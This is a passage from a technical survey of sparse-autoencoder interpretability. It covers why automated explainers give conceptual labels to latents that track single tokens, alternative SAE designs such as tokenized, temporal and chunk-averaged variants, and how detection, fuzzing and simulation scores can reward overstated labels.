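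The first letter of a word is a convenient test for absorption because the right answer is always known, but it is a property of spelling rather than meaning. The same logic applies whenever one property always implies another, so a latent for birds could fail to activate on "sparrow". A concept latent that misses certain examples may therefore not be a token latent with an overstated label. Absorption is a plausible explanation if the misses cluster on a few words that have their own latents. The label would still be inaccurate, but it would also be wrong to conclude that the latent merely tracked words.

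Absorption changes the dictionary itself. In Ma and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the dictionary is perfect, and information is lost because representing it would add too much to the penalty. Absorption also makes token latents more complicated than they look. The latent for "short" responds to one word, but what it adds to the reconstruction includes a property that the word shares with thousands of others.

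### Moving tokens into a lookup table

If latents spend much of their capacity on reconstructing common tokens, one solution is to reconstruct those tokens some other way. Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized SAE adds a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the current token's vector to the usual reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x_t) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$$

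The encoder is unchanged. Each table entry starts close to the activation its token produces alone, and training then adjusts it. The latents only need to account for what context adds.

In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality six to ten times faster. Tokenized SAEs also did better on Pythia-1.4B, a larger model. Replacing the real activations at layer 12 with a standard SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the tokenized version. The gain was smaller at layer 20 (15.5% versus 12.1%). All the Pythia SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so these results are preliminary.

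The lookup table also changed the latents that the SAEs learned. Fewer than 5% of the latents in each tokenized SAE responded to any single token presented alone. In the small blind scoring described earlier, the lookup table raised the latents' average complexity score from 1.7 to 3.0 for one SAE design and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another.

The improvement supports the frequency account, since storing common tokens in a separate table left more latents for other things. But the table handles only single tokens, so a latent for "New York" or "due to" can still be useful for reconstruction. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that most res-jb latents reconstruct common token pairs. A table of longer sequences would cover more of these cases but would have to be far larger. Even the single-token table for GPT-2 has about 39 million numbers, roughly twice as many as the encoder and decoder of the SAE it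 supplements.

### Rewarding latents that stay active

A different approach relies on the assumption that a text's topic usually changes more slowly than its words. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) builds this assumption into training. It reserves 20% of the latents for high-level information. These latents have to reconstruct each activation as well as they can by themselves, and the full set then reconstructs it in more detail.

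An additional loss pushes the high-level latents to behave similarly on neighboring tokens. For each text $i$ in a batch of $N$, let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level activations at one token and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ those at the token before it. With $s$ for cosine similarity, the first half of this loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\right)}$$

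The second half makes the same comparison in the other direction. The loss is low when a token's high-level activations resemble its neighbor's more than those from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the loss could be low even if the latents stayed constant everywhere.

Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, then used probes on the latents to predict a question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than standard designs on the first two, with little or no loss on the third. In an ablation on Pythia, replacing the comparison loss with a simpler penalty on differences between neighbors lowered probe accuracy by 0.07 for subject and 0.10 for identifying the question, so the comparison with other texts contributed to the gains.

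On Gemma, the temporal SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the two standard designs, explaining 75% of the variance compared with their 75% and 76%. All three also had the same average label score, 0.83, so the score did not reflect that the temporal SAE's latents were more informative about subject matter.

However, a latent that stays active is not necessarily conceptual, since one for legal boilerplate or numbered lists could be just as steady. Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages and found that some latents kept firing after the subject had changed. They suggest that the model retains information about the earlier passage. A label naming the earlier topic would not describe the later text on which the latent was firing.

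The opposite problem is that some concepts are brief. A writer may reconsider a step in a single sentence, and a loss that rewards steadiness does not encourage the SAE to represent that moment among its high-level latents. *Beyond Token Scale* trained a temporal SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and included it in the census described earlier. Only 16.8% of the temporal SAE's latents qualified as high-level, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE, which is some evidence of these limits.

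The fixed 20% share is also somewhat arbitrary. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each latent should last. Each latent $j$ has a learned coefficient $\rho_j$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much of its previous state it carries forward:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \rho_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\rho_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's response to the current token, and the decoder uses the state $h_j^{(t)}$. Training can raise $\rho_j$ if carrying information forward improves reconstruction. For most latents, $\rho_j remained low, so they stayed fast and local, and only a small fraction became slow. The slowest latents predicted a text's current subject nearly as well as latents that researchers chose using subject labels. This suggests that slow contextual information is present, but that reconstructing individual tokens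 mostly favors fast latents.

Luo and colleagues also found traces of slower-changing information in standard SAEs. After a latent fired, later activations still pointed partly in its direction, even though a standard SAE encodes each token separately. The effect lasted longer in real documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. A standard latent that fires on one word may therefore miss information that is still present several words later.

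### Averaging over a whole turn

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) change only the SAE's input. They train the SAE to reconstruct the average activation over a whole conversation turn. Details of individual tokens vary from position to position and largely cancel out in the average, while topic and style affect many positions and remain.

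One experiment compared turn-averaged and per-token SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Claude labeled the latents, and another language model compared the resulting lists of labels with a structured summary of each turn. It judged the turn-averaged list to be the more complete description in 87.9% of comparisons on average. But when the judge had to use the labels to pick out the right turn from ten candidates, it was 95.0% accurate with per-token labels and 73.9% accurate with turn-averaged ones. Specific words are more useful than topic and style for telling texts apart, even though topic and style describe a text well.

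The turn-averaged SAE also reconstructs individual tokens too poorly to be usable on them. An SAE that always outputs zero would have a reconstruction error of 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested SAE uses half of its latents to reconstruct the average and all of them to reconstruct each token. It comes close to the specialized SAEs on both tasks, but its labels usually did worse than the per-token labels in the comparisons of completeness.

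The win rate also depended heavily on the judge. In a separate check with four judging setups, turn-averaged labels won between 49.1% and 83.1% of comparisons. The lowest figure came from a setup that Der and colleagues consider unreliable, in which they supplied the start of the judge's answer. The explainer also received different prompts for the two kinds of latent. Prompts for per-token latents included the individual tokens on which the latent fired strongly, while prompts for turn-averaged latents included only the text and a single value. Some of the difference in the labels may therefore come from the prompts rather than the latents.

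One of the paper's examples shows that averaging does not prevent overstated labels. A chatbot gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. A turn-averaged latent labeled as being about "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" fired on this reply, and none of the per-token labels mentioned an error. Der and colleagues take this as evidence that the turn-averaged SAE captures incorrectness. But the other activating examples they print also begin with "The highest number below" and are about avoiding a digit. All the answers are wrong, so the examples fit both this label and one that only describes the type of puzzle. Testing the latent on correct answers to the same puzzles would show whether it responds to the mistake.

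### Averaging over chunks of ordinary text

*Beyond Token Scale* applies averaging to ordinary text, in chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. It compares three designs:

- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average activation of the chunk it encodes.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighboring chunk from the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so a shared topic is more useful than the exact wording of either one.
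- Joint-Chunk does both, with half of its latents available for predicting the neighbor.

The researchers trained these and two token-level SAEs on the same billion tokens, with 65,536 latents each. Mean-Chunk roughly doubled the share of high-level latents, from 17.2% for the standard token-level SAE to 34.8%, though most of its latents were still not high-level. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE.

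The researchers selected one latent from each SAE to detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. They then had a language model write new passages that changed plan without using cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66% of these passages, while the latent from each token-level SAE detected fewer than 5%.

This comparison is harder on the token-level SAEs than on Mean-Chunk. Besides the usual cue words, the rewrites removed words that had activated the token-level latents. A companion set of passages without backtracking included such words to test whether they caused false alarms. The researchers did not build a matching test around the words that most activated Mean-Chunk's latent. The 66% shows that this latent does not depend on the usual cues, but it may still respond to other words common when plans change, such as those for obstacles and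 alternatives. Removing those words too would make the comparison fairer.

### What happens when the explainer may not name a token

The labels in *Beyond Token Scale* raise a separate problem. Its explainer prompt calls for a general pattern, such as a topic, style or intent, and includes the instruction "Do not search for a trigger token". The scoring prompt has a similar one. The researchers used these prompts for all five SAEs so that every label would describe a whole passage.

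This is reasonable for a chunk-level latent, which has one activation for the whole chunk, but it rules out the correct answer for a token latent. If a latent responds to "wait", the explainer cannot write "the word 'wait'" and has to find a theme in the passages instead. When the passages have little else in common, the label will predict badly and the latent will get a low score, even though its behavior is simple. When they do share a theme, the latent may get a good score for an overstated label.

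The paper's interpretability score therefore measures how well a passage-level description fits each latent. It does not show that chunk-level latents are easier to describe in general, because many token latents have short, accurate descriptions that the prompt excludes. The steering results have the same weakness. A judge rated whether increasing a latent's activation moved the model's output towards the latent's label, so a latent that reliably made the model write "wait" could score poorly if its label named something else.

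The 34.8% and 17.2% figures do not depend on these labels, because they come from the census, where the judge could choose a surface rule and did not know which SAE a latent came from. They are therefore better evidence that averaging changes the latents themselves, although some trigger words could have been harder to spot because the judge did not see the activation values. The backtracking test does not use the labels either, because the researchers chose its latents by their activations. A fair comparison of the labels would let the explainer name either a word or a theme for every SAE, then test each label on passages that contain the word without the theme or the theme without the word.

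## Why do explainers write conceptual labels for token latents?

The evidence explainers receive often fits a word and an idea equally well, and many prompts steer them towards the idea. The chunk-level prompt that rules out trigger tokens is an extreme case, but standard prompts for ordinary SAEs contain milder versions of the same instruction. Researchers have measured how several of these design choices affect label scores, but the evidence that the choices favor concepts over tokens comes mostly from the wording of the prompts and from individual latents.

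### What the explainer sees

Many public labels come from Neuronpedia, which offers several explainers. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) reprints two of its prompts. One follows OpenAI's original method and puts every token on its own line, with a number from 0 to 10 for how strongly the latent fired. The other follows the EleutherAI pipeline and shows ordinary text, with markers around the tokens that exceed 60% of the latent's maximum activation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) describes the full pipeline, which uses more examples and a wider range of activations.

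| Prompt | Examples | Tokens in each | Source of examples | How the explainer sees firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, OpenAI style | 5 | Up to 64 | Strongest activations | A number for every token |
| Neuronpedia, EleutherAI style | 20 | Up to 32 | Strongest activations | Markers |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 | 32 | Whole range of activations | Markers and strengths |

All three use only passages that activate the latent. Suppose a latent fires on the word "verdict", and its 20 strongest passages are all court reports. The labels "the word 'verdict'" and "court decisions" both fit every passage. A report of a court decision that doesn't contain the word would rule out the second label, but the explainer is never given one because the latent doesn't fire on it.

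Repetition of one word across the examples is still a clue that a latent tracks that word, and it is much more informative when the examples come from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. A latent for court decisions should also fire on words like "ruling" and "acquitted". If "verdict" accounted for half of its activations, the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones would all fall on that word would be $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. But the same latent might fire most strongly on "verdict" and more weakly on the other words, so its 20 strongest activations could all fall on "verdict".

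A Gemma-2-9B latent studied by Paulo and colleagues illustrates this. Using only the strongest examples, the explainer wrote a label that began "The concept of a buffer" and went on to physical barriers, chemistry and data processing. Using examples from the whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A scoring model told activating passages from others with 93% accuracy using the second label and 74% using the first. The most obvious link between buffers, buffs and Buffy is the letters "buff", but even the better label listed several meanings instead of naming that spelling.

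A shared topic is not the only source of the error, because the explainer can also replace a word with its meaning. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, print several latents from Gemma 3 27B whose top examples consistently peak on one word:

| Word | Neuronpedia's label |
|---|---|
| "forever" | lasting, enduring, eternal states |
| "nasty" | describing bad or unpleasant things |
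| "sometimes" | introduces contingencies |
| "lively" | energetic social activities and atmospheres |

The passages for "nasty" concern people, infections, substances and software, so no shared topic could have misled the explainer. It apparently identified the word and described its meaning. More varied passages would not have prevented this. The explainer would have needed examples showing that the latent does not activate on "horrible" or "vile", if that is true. Meng and colleagues chose these cases for illustration and did not test synonyms, but the broader labels are doubtful because the same word recurs across such varied texts.

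### How instructions favor ideas

When the examples fit two labels, the prompt's wording can determine which one the explainer writes. The OpenAI-style prompt includes the instruction "Don't list examples of words." The EleutherAI-style prompt includes "Don't focus on giving examples of important tokens" and an instruction to summarize the patterns instead. These instructions are presumably meant to prevent long lists, and an explainer can still write "the word 'forever'" under either one. But the correct label for a token latent names the token that appears in the examples, and both instructions discourage naming it.

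The worked examples in the prompts also set a conceptual style for labels. In one example from the OpenAI-style prompt, the neuron activates only on "arrest", in a phrase about cardiac arrest. The sample answer is "words related to physical medical conditions", although "cardiac" has an activation of zero. The neuron may well have responded to other medical words, but the explainer learns from this example to infer a field of meaning from a single word. An example in the EleutherAI-style prompt marks "house", "box", "smoking area" and "way?", and its sample answer is about objects that contain something, although "way" does not fit that description.

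Both prompts also include an answer about form. One is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'", and the other concerns the token "er" at the end of comparative adjectives. The prompts therefore allow explanations that describe spelling, so they alone cannot explain every conceptual label.

Pressure to shorten labels can also make them ambiguous. In 2025 Neuronpedia introduced an explainer that omits padding such as "tokens related to the word 'story'" (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a revision of the OpenAI-style prompt, similarly includes an instruction to leave out "phrases related to...". The shorter labels are easier to scan, but "story" alone could refer to the word or to storytelling. Neuronpedia labels one unit in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B "explains". This label shows that explainers do sometimes name a token, but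 readers have to guess whether it means the word or the act of explaining.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) goes further and bans labels of the form "xxx tokens" and "xxx words". Its prompt tells the explainer to use two to six words, preferably, and recommends "negation / denial" over "negative words". The recommended label is broader, because someone can deny an accusation without using "not" or "never". The prompt also tells the explainer to expect surface features in shallow layers and "abstract / behavioral features" in middle ones. This is reasonable on average, but Dooms and Wilhelm found many latents for single words well past the middle of GPT-2 Small. The prompt therefore encourages the explainer to look for an abstraction in such a latent before it reads any examples.

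Some explainers look for a general pattern with little prompting. In one Neuronpedia entry, where the explainer's reasoning ended up in the label field, the explainer lists "what does" as "a prominent example" and then writes "Let's look for a more general pattern", though it later calls the phrase "a very strong candidate". The search was justified because the latent had also fired on "link", "rocket" and "within". If a latent fired only on one phrase, the same search would produce a label that was too general.

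### What researchers have tested

Paulo and colleagues varied the explainer's input for more than 500 latents and scored each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. The table shows the median accuracy in distinguishing the two kinds of passage, where 0.5 is chance.

| Choice | Options and median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source of examples | Strongest only 0.72, whole range 0.74 |
| Number of examples | 10: 0.71, 40: 0.74, 60: 0.73 |
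| Activation strengths | Absent 0.73, present 0.74 |
| Explainer | Llama 8B 0.70, Llama 70B 0.74, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.75, human 0.74 |

The differences are small. A person who labeled 100 of the latents did no better than the larger models, so the examples may have limited the labels more than the explainer's ability did. Step-by-step reasoning did not help either. In earlier tests, EleutherAI found that it made explainers focus on extraneous details and write vague labels.

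Because overstated labels can also score well, these experiments don't measure how often each choice leads the explainer to give a token latent a conceptual label. They also don't test the most relevant change, which is giving the explainer passages where the concept is present but the latent doesn't activate. Comparing Neuronpedia's two prompts doesn't isolate a cause either, because they differ in the number, length and format of the examples as well as in their instructions. On GPT-2 Small, Boggust and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 0.86 for the EleutherAI-style labels and 0.79 for the OpenAI-style ones.

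### "Hates" and Dart

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two faulty labels that look alike but have different errors. The first is for a latent in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5, working as the explainer on Neuronpedia, labeled it "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". When a language model wrote a text from this label, using "checks", "signs" and "sends", the latent did not fire. The paper's own system labeled the latent as film titles that include the word "Hates". A text listing invented titles, such as "The Dog Hates Mondays", produced an activation of 12.44.

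He et al. call GPT-5's label a false abstraction. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label was probably true of the examples, but the latent does not respond to such verbs in general. The explainer replaced a word with its category, as in labeling "forever" as "eternal states", though here the category is grammatical instead of topical.

The corrected label may still be wrong about the films. The successful text contained both "Hates" and film titles, so it cannot show whether the latent fires only when both are present. A tester should also try "She hates Mondays" in a diary entry and a list of film titles without the word "hates". If the latent fired on the diary entry but not on the list, "film titles" would also overstate what the latent tracks.

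The other latent is in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Neuronpedia labeled it "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text about an HTML template did not activate it. The label from He and colleagues named the programming language Dart, its core library and several specific terms, and a text using them produced an activation of 135.54. The original label was wrong only in being far too broad, since Dart falls within the field it named.

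However, breadth and false abstraction can occur together. The successful Dart text contained "dart:core", "Zone", "async" and "Future", among other terms, and the latent could be responding to just one of them. Testing the latent on Dart code without those terms would help show whether "Dart" is the right level of description.

Both invented texts activated their latents more strongly than any passage stored on Neuronpedia. The stored maximum was 80.59 for the Dart latent and 2.97 for the "Hates" latent. The explainer's examples may therefore not have included the clearest cases.

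### Training an explainer on activations

SAEExplainer, the system behind these corrections, does not read activating passages when it writes a label. It receives the latent's decoder vector, which He and colleagues add to the internal activations of a language model from the same family as the one under study. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels from the vectors.
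2. For each of several thousand new latents, it writes six candidate labels. Another model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Training then makes the best candidate more likely than a plausible one with a clearly lower score. He and colleagues do this twice.

For the evaluation, a language model writes ten sentences from each label. A sentence counts as a success if it activates the latent at more than half of its stored maximum. The table gives the success rates for 300 new latents per layer.

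| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 21.0% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 27.8% | 49.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 33.9% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25 | 27.9% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, 10 | 37.6% | 35.3% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B, 22 | 16.2% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

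Stronger explainers usually helped, and training on activations helped further. This test is good at detecting labels like "third-person singular verbs" because most sentences written from them will not contain the trigger, but it is poor at detecting labels that add an unnecessary theme to the right word. For example, sentences written from "film titles that include 'Hates'" will pass even if the latent fires on "Hates" everywhere.

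In a smaller test that is more informative on this point, three annotators read a label and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activated the latent, and picked the text they thought had activated it. On average, they chose correctly for 43.7 of 50 latents with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels. A label that only gave the topic would not help much with this choice, so the better labels must contain something more specific.

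### Training an explainer on existing labels

SAEVerbalizer also writes labels from decoder vectors alone, but Meng and colleagues trained it only to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels, after using a language model to filter out those that were vague or did not match the examples. For the "forever", "nasty" and "sometimes" latents, its labels were just those words. It labeled another latent "guess what", where Neuronpedia had "guessing or asking questions". But it labeled a latent for "lively" as "lively atmosphere", although the latent also peaked on that word in passages about debates and music, and it labeled a latent for "utmost" as "utmost importance".

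Trained on 48,000 labels, SAEVerbalizer agreed with Neuronpedia on 52.3% to 80.5% of latents in layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, depending on the test set. These rates don't measure how often it corrects an overstated label. The judge counted two labels as agreeing if they were synonyms, one included the other, or they were strongly associated, so "forever" and "eternal states" would probably count as agreeing. The training labels also came from explainers that read top-activating examples, so SAEVerbalizer can learn the explainers' mistakes without seeing the passages that caused them.

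### Showing tokens and contrasts

Changing the prompt takes less work than training a new explainer. Lin describes an explainer that receives separate lists of each passage's highest-activating token, the token that follows it, and the tokens whose probability the latent raises most. A word that recurs in every passage is hard to miss in these lists. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* gives the settings as 24 tokens of text around each peak and the top ten promoted tokens.

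Lin's clearest example is a unit from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. The older prompt produced the label "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. The new prompt showed the explainer that the next token was "8" every time, and it produced "say 8". Lin presents individual successes, not an overall comparison. The idea predates Lin's prompt. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the original OpenAI study also had GPT-4 write explanations from a table of each token's average activation.

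To generate semantic regexes, Boggust and colleagues prompt the explainer to look first for an exact phrase inside the markers, then for grammatical variants, then for words with related meanings, and finally for a topic shared by all the examples. The resulting label uses a fixed notation that distinguishes these cases. For one latent, the EleutherAI-style prompt produced a long label that names the sequence 54 and describes it as a year, a time or some other number, often linked to events. The semantic regex for the same latent is `[:symbol 54:]`, which means only the exact string "54".

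The regexes averaged 0.81 accuracy on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.86 for the prose labels, but they were often more useful to people. In a study, 24 AI experts wrote phrases that should activate a latent and one similar phrase that should not. They did as well or better with the regexes on nine of the 12 latents. One latent fired on forms of "expected to", and its prose label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant therefore expected the latent not to fire on a sentence about someone who did not know what "expected to" meant, but it fired strongly. Boggust and colleagues had checked every label in the study for accuracy, so a true remark about the phrase's usual meaning misled the expert.

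Other prompts add contrasting examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the explainer ten activating and ten non-activating documents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes documents with the lowest activations. Its prompt describes some units as "token-level" and others as "concept-level", which at least presents both kinds of answer as normal.

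Randomly chosen non-activating documents often won't show whether a latent tracks a token or a concept. If it tracks only the token, none of these documents can contain that token, so only those that express the concept in other words are useful. If 1% of them do, a random sample of ten will include at least one only about 10% of the time. Researchers would do better to search deliberately for synonyms and texts on the same topic.

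### Labels that are too literal

Pushing explainers towards tokens can cause the opposite error, where a conceptual latent gets a token label. The prompt in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) requires every answer to name something visible in the marked tokens and forbids descriptions such as "mathematical" and "reasoning". This would prevent many overstated labels, but an explainer could not describe a latent that responds to reasoning in varied wording. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* instead instructs the explainer to "NOT restrict" itself to the marked tokens. That is good advice for a token-in-context latent, but it risks an overstated label when a latent responds to a word anywhere.

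Documented cases of overly literal labels are rarer. The best one comes from Paulo and colleagues. When they gave the explainer examples from the whole range of a latent's activations, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. Given only the strongest examples, it wrote a label about food, often leftovers. The food label was 89% accurate and the grammatical one 54%. Wider sampling helped with "buffer", but here it hid the pattern. The grammatical label was wrong, but the latent could still be tracking the word "leftovers" rather than a concept.

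Training on activations creates a similar risk. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate labels per latent from two to ten, sentences written from the final labels activated the latents more often. But a judge became worse at using the labels to recognize text the model wrote with the latent forced high. They suggest that selecting for strong activation narrows the labels, which then omit part of the latent's broader meaning. Lin acknowledges that the list-based explainer may similarly miss subtle patterns spread over longer texts, though Lin had not found an example.

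## Why can an overstated label score well?

An overstated label can score well because the standard scores compare texts that activate a latent with random texts that don't. If the latent tracks a word that usually appears alongside an idea, nearly every activating text contains both the word and the idea, and nearly every random text contains neither. A label that names the idea then leads to almost the same predictions as one that names the word.

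### How the scores work

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring in 2023. A language model reads the label and a passage, then predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_i$ and the real activations $a_i$ over all tokens in the test passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

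Suppose we test the invented "wait" latent, labeled "reconsidering an earlier step", on the passages "Wait, I dropped the minus sign." and "The kettle boils in three minutes." The latent fires at 8 on "Wait" and at 0 everywhere else. From the label, the simulator predicts 8 on "Wait", 4 on "dropped" and 0 everywhere else. Counting each word and punctuation mark as a token, the correlation is 0.89. The label is wrong, but it leads the simulator to the right token because "wait" signals the correction.

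Now suppose the passages are "Wait for the kettle to boil." and "I dropped the minus sign, so the total is wrong." The simulator predicts 0 throughout the first passage, then 4 on "dropped" and 8 on "wrong" in the second. The correlation is −0.08.

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated the cost at about $4,700 per million latents with GPT-4o mini, compared with $125 for each of two other tests, detection and fuzzing.

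For detection, researchers collect 50 texts on which the latent fires, five from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 20 random texts on which it does not fire. A scoring model reads the label and five texts at a time and picks out the ones it expects to activate the latent. The usual summary is balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of text equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating texts accepted} + \text{share of other texts rejected}\right)$$

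Chance is 0.5. The exact numbers vary between pipelines, but the procedure is much the same.

Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. Researchers mark the tokens on which the latent fired in 50 activating texts, and randomly chosen tokens on which it did not fire in another 20. The scoring model reads the label and decides which texts are marked correctly. Some later versions put the incorrect markers in non-activating texts instead.

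Fuzzing can pass an overstated label, although its markers show exactly where the latent fires. For the "wait" latent, the scorer only has to choose between a marked "Wait" and a marked word such as "minus". "Reconsidering an earlier step" fits "Wait" better, so the label passes. EleutherAI also found on manual inspection that fuzzing failed badly on the wrongly marked texts, even though their markers were on random tokens.

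### A 96% score for the wrong label

Suppose a detection test for the "wait" latent uses 50 texts that activate it and 50 random texts that don't. All the activating texts contain "wait", and in 48 the writer reconsiders a step. None of the random texts contain "wait", but in two the writer reconsiders a step using other words. Assume the scorer applies the label perfectly.

| | Writer reconsiders, so the label predicts firing | Writer does not, so the label predicts silence |
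|---|---|---|
| 50 activating texts | 48 right | 2 wrong |
| 50 random texts | 2 wrong | 48 right |

The conceptual label is right on 96 of 100 texts, so it scores 96%, while "the word 'wait'" would score 100%. The two labels differ only on the four texts that contain the word without the idea or the idea without the word. If all 100 texts were of these two kinds, the conceptual label would score 0%, or slightly more with a real scorer that sometimes misapplied it.

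A gap of four points is easy to miss because scores depend heavily on which examples are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change when researchers vary parts of the pipeline that shouldn't matter. They scored about 250 latents per experiment in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects stable differences between latents. When they drew new random sets of activating examples, this share was 0.18 for detection on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, so most of the variation in a latent's score came from the choice of examples.

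Fuzzing was also sensitive to the wording of the label. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the labels, the intraclass correlation for fuzzing was 0.24 on Pythia and 0.27 on Apertus, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. The study tests reliability, not whether a score measures the right thing. But researchers should not put much weight on the difference between a label that scores 96% and one that scores 100% after a single draw.

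The 96% also depends on where the activating texts come from. In worked solutions to mathematics problems, "wait" often introduces a correction. In recipes and travel guides it usually doesn't, so a latent that fires on every "wait" will produce many activating texts that the label doesn't fit. If only 25 of the 50 activating texts showed reconsidering, the score would fall to 73%, which is still well above chance even though the label would be wrong about half of the latent's activations.

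### Precision, recall and rare latents

A label's recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label. Its precision is the share of texts fitting the label on which the latent fires. In the 100-text test, both are 48/50, or 96%. But half of the test's texts are activating, whereas most latents fire rarely, and precision depends heavily on how often the latent fires.

Let $p$ be the share of texts in the whole corpus that activate the latent, $r$ the label's recall, and $q$ the share of non-activating texts that fit the label anyway. Then

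$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,q}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + (1 - q)}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy does not depend on $p$. With $r = 0.96$ and $q = 0.04$, as in the example, it is always 96%, but precision falls quickly as the latent becomes rarer.

| Share of texts that activate the latent | Balanced accuracy | Precision in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 96% |
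| 10% | 96% | 73% |
| 1% | 96% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 2.3% |

In the last row, the latent is inactive on more than 97% of the texts that fit its label. Anyone using it to find places where a writer reconsiders a step would miss nearly all of them, despite the excellent score.

This helps explain a warning about simulation scores in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). Bills and colleagues had found a "don't stop" neuron, and a label covering every "stop" still scored well for it. The label had good recall because every activating text contained "stop". Its precision was poor, but the test was unlikely to detect this because random passages seldom contain "stop". Gao and colleagues expected the problem to become more severe as SAEs grow and latents become sparser and more specific. The table shows this pattern for a label that stays equally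 broad.

A conceptual label for the same neuron, such as "encouragement to persevere", would also have lower recall, because it does not fit "I can't stop sneezing". It would fit "keep going", on which the neuron would not fire. A score weighted towards recall might penalise the first error but probably not the second.

Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to measure precision properly with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they described latents with token patterns instead. For each of up to 16 activating texts, they found the shortest ending that still activated the latent at half strength or more, then replaced its tokens one at a time with padding to see which ones mattered. The resulting patterns contain wildcards, and matching them against a large corpus takes very little compute. The patterns for one latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so the latent nearly always fired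 when a pattern matched, but the patterns missed almost half of its activations. High values for both would be good evidence that a latent tracks tokens. Low values are harder to interpret, because the latent could respond to a concept, to more tokens than the sample contained, or to nothing recognizable.

### Scores that owe little to the label

Some high scores don't require a label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 Small latents. The positive examples had markers on 1.9 tokens on average and the negative examples on 3.6, because the software used different rules to decide how many tokens to mark in each. A rule that was given the number of markers on the negatives in each test, and that only counted markers, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models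 that had read the labels.

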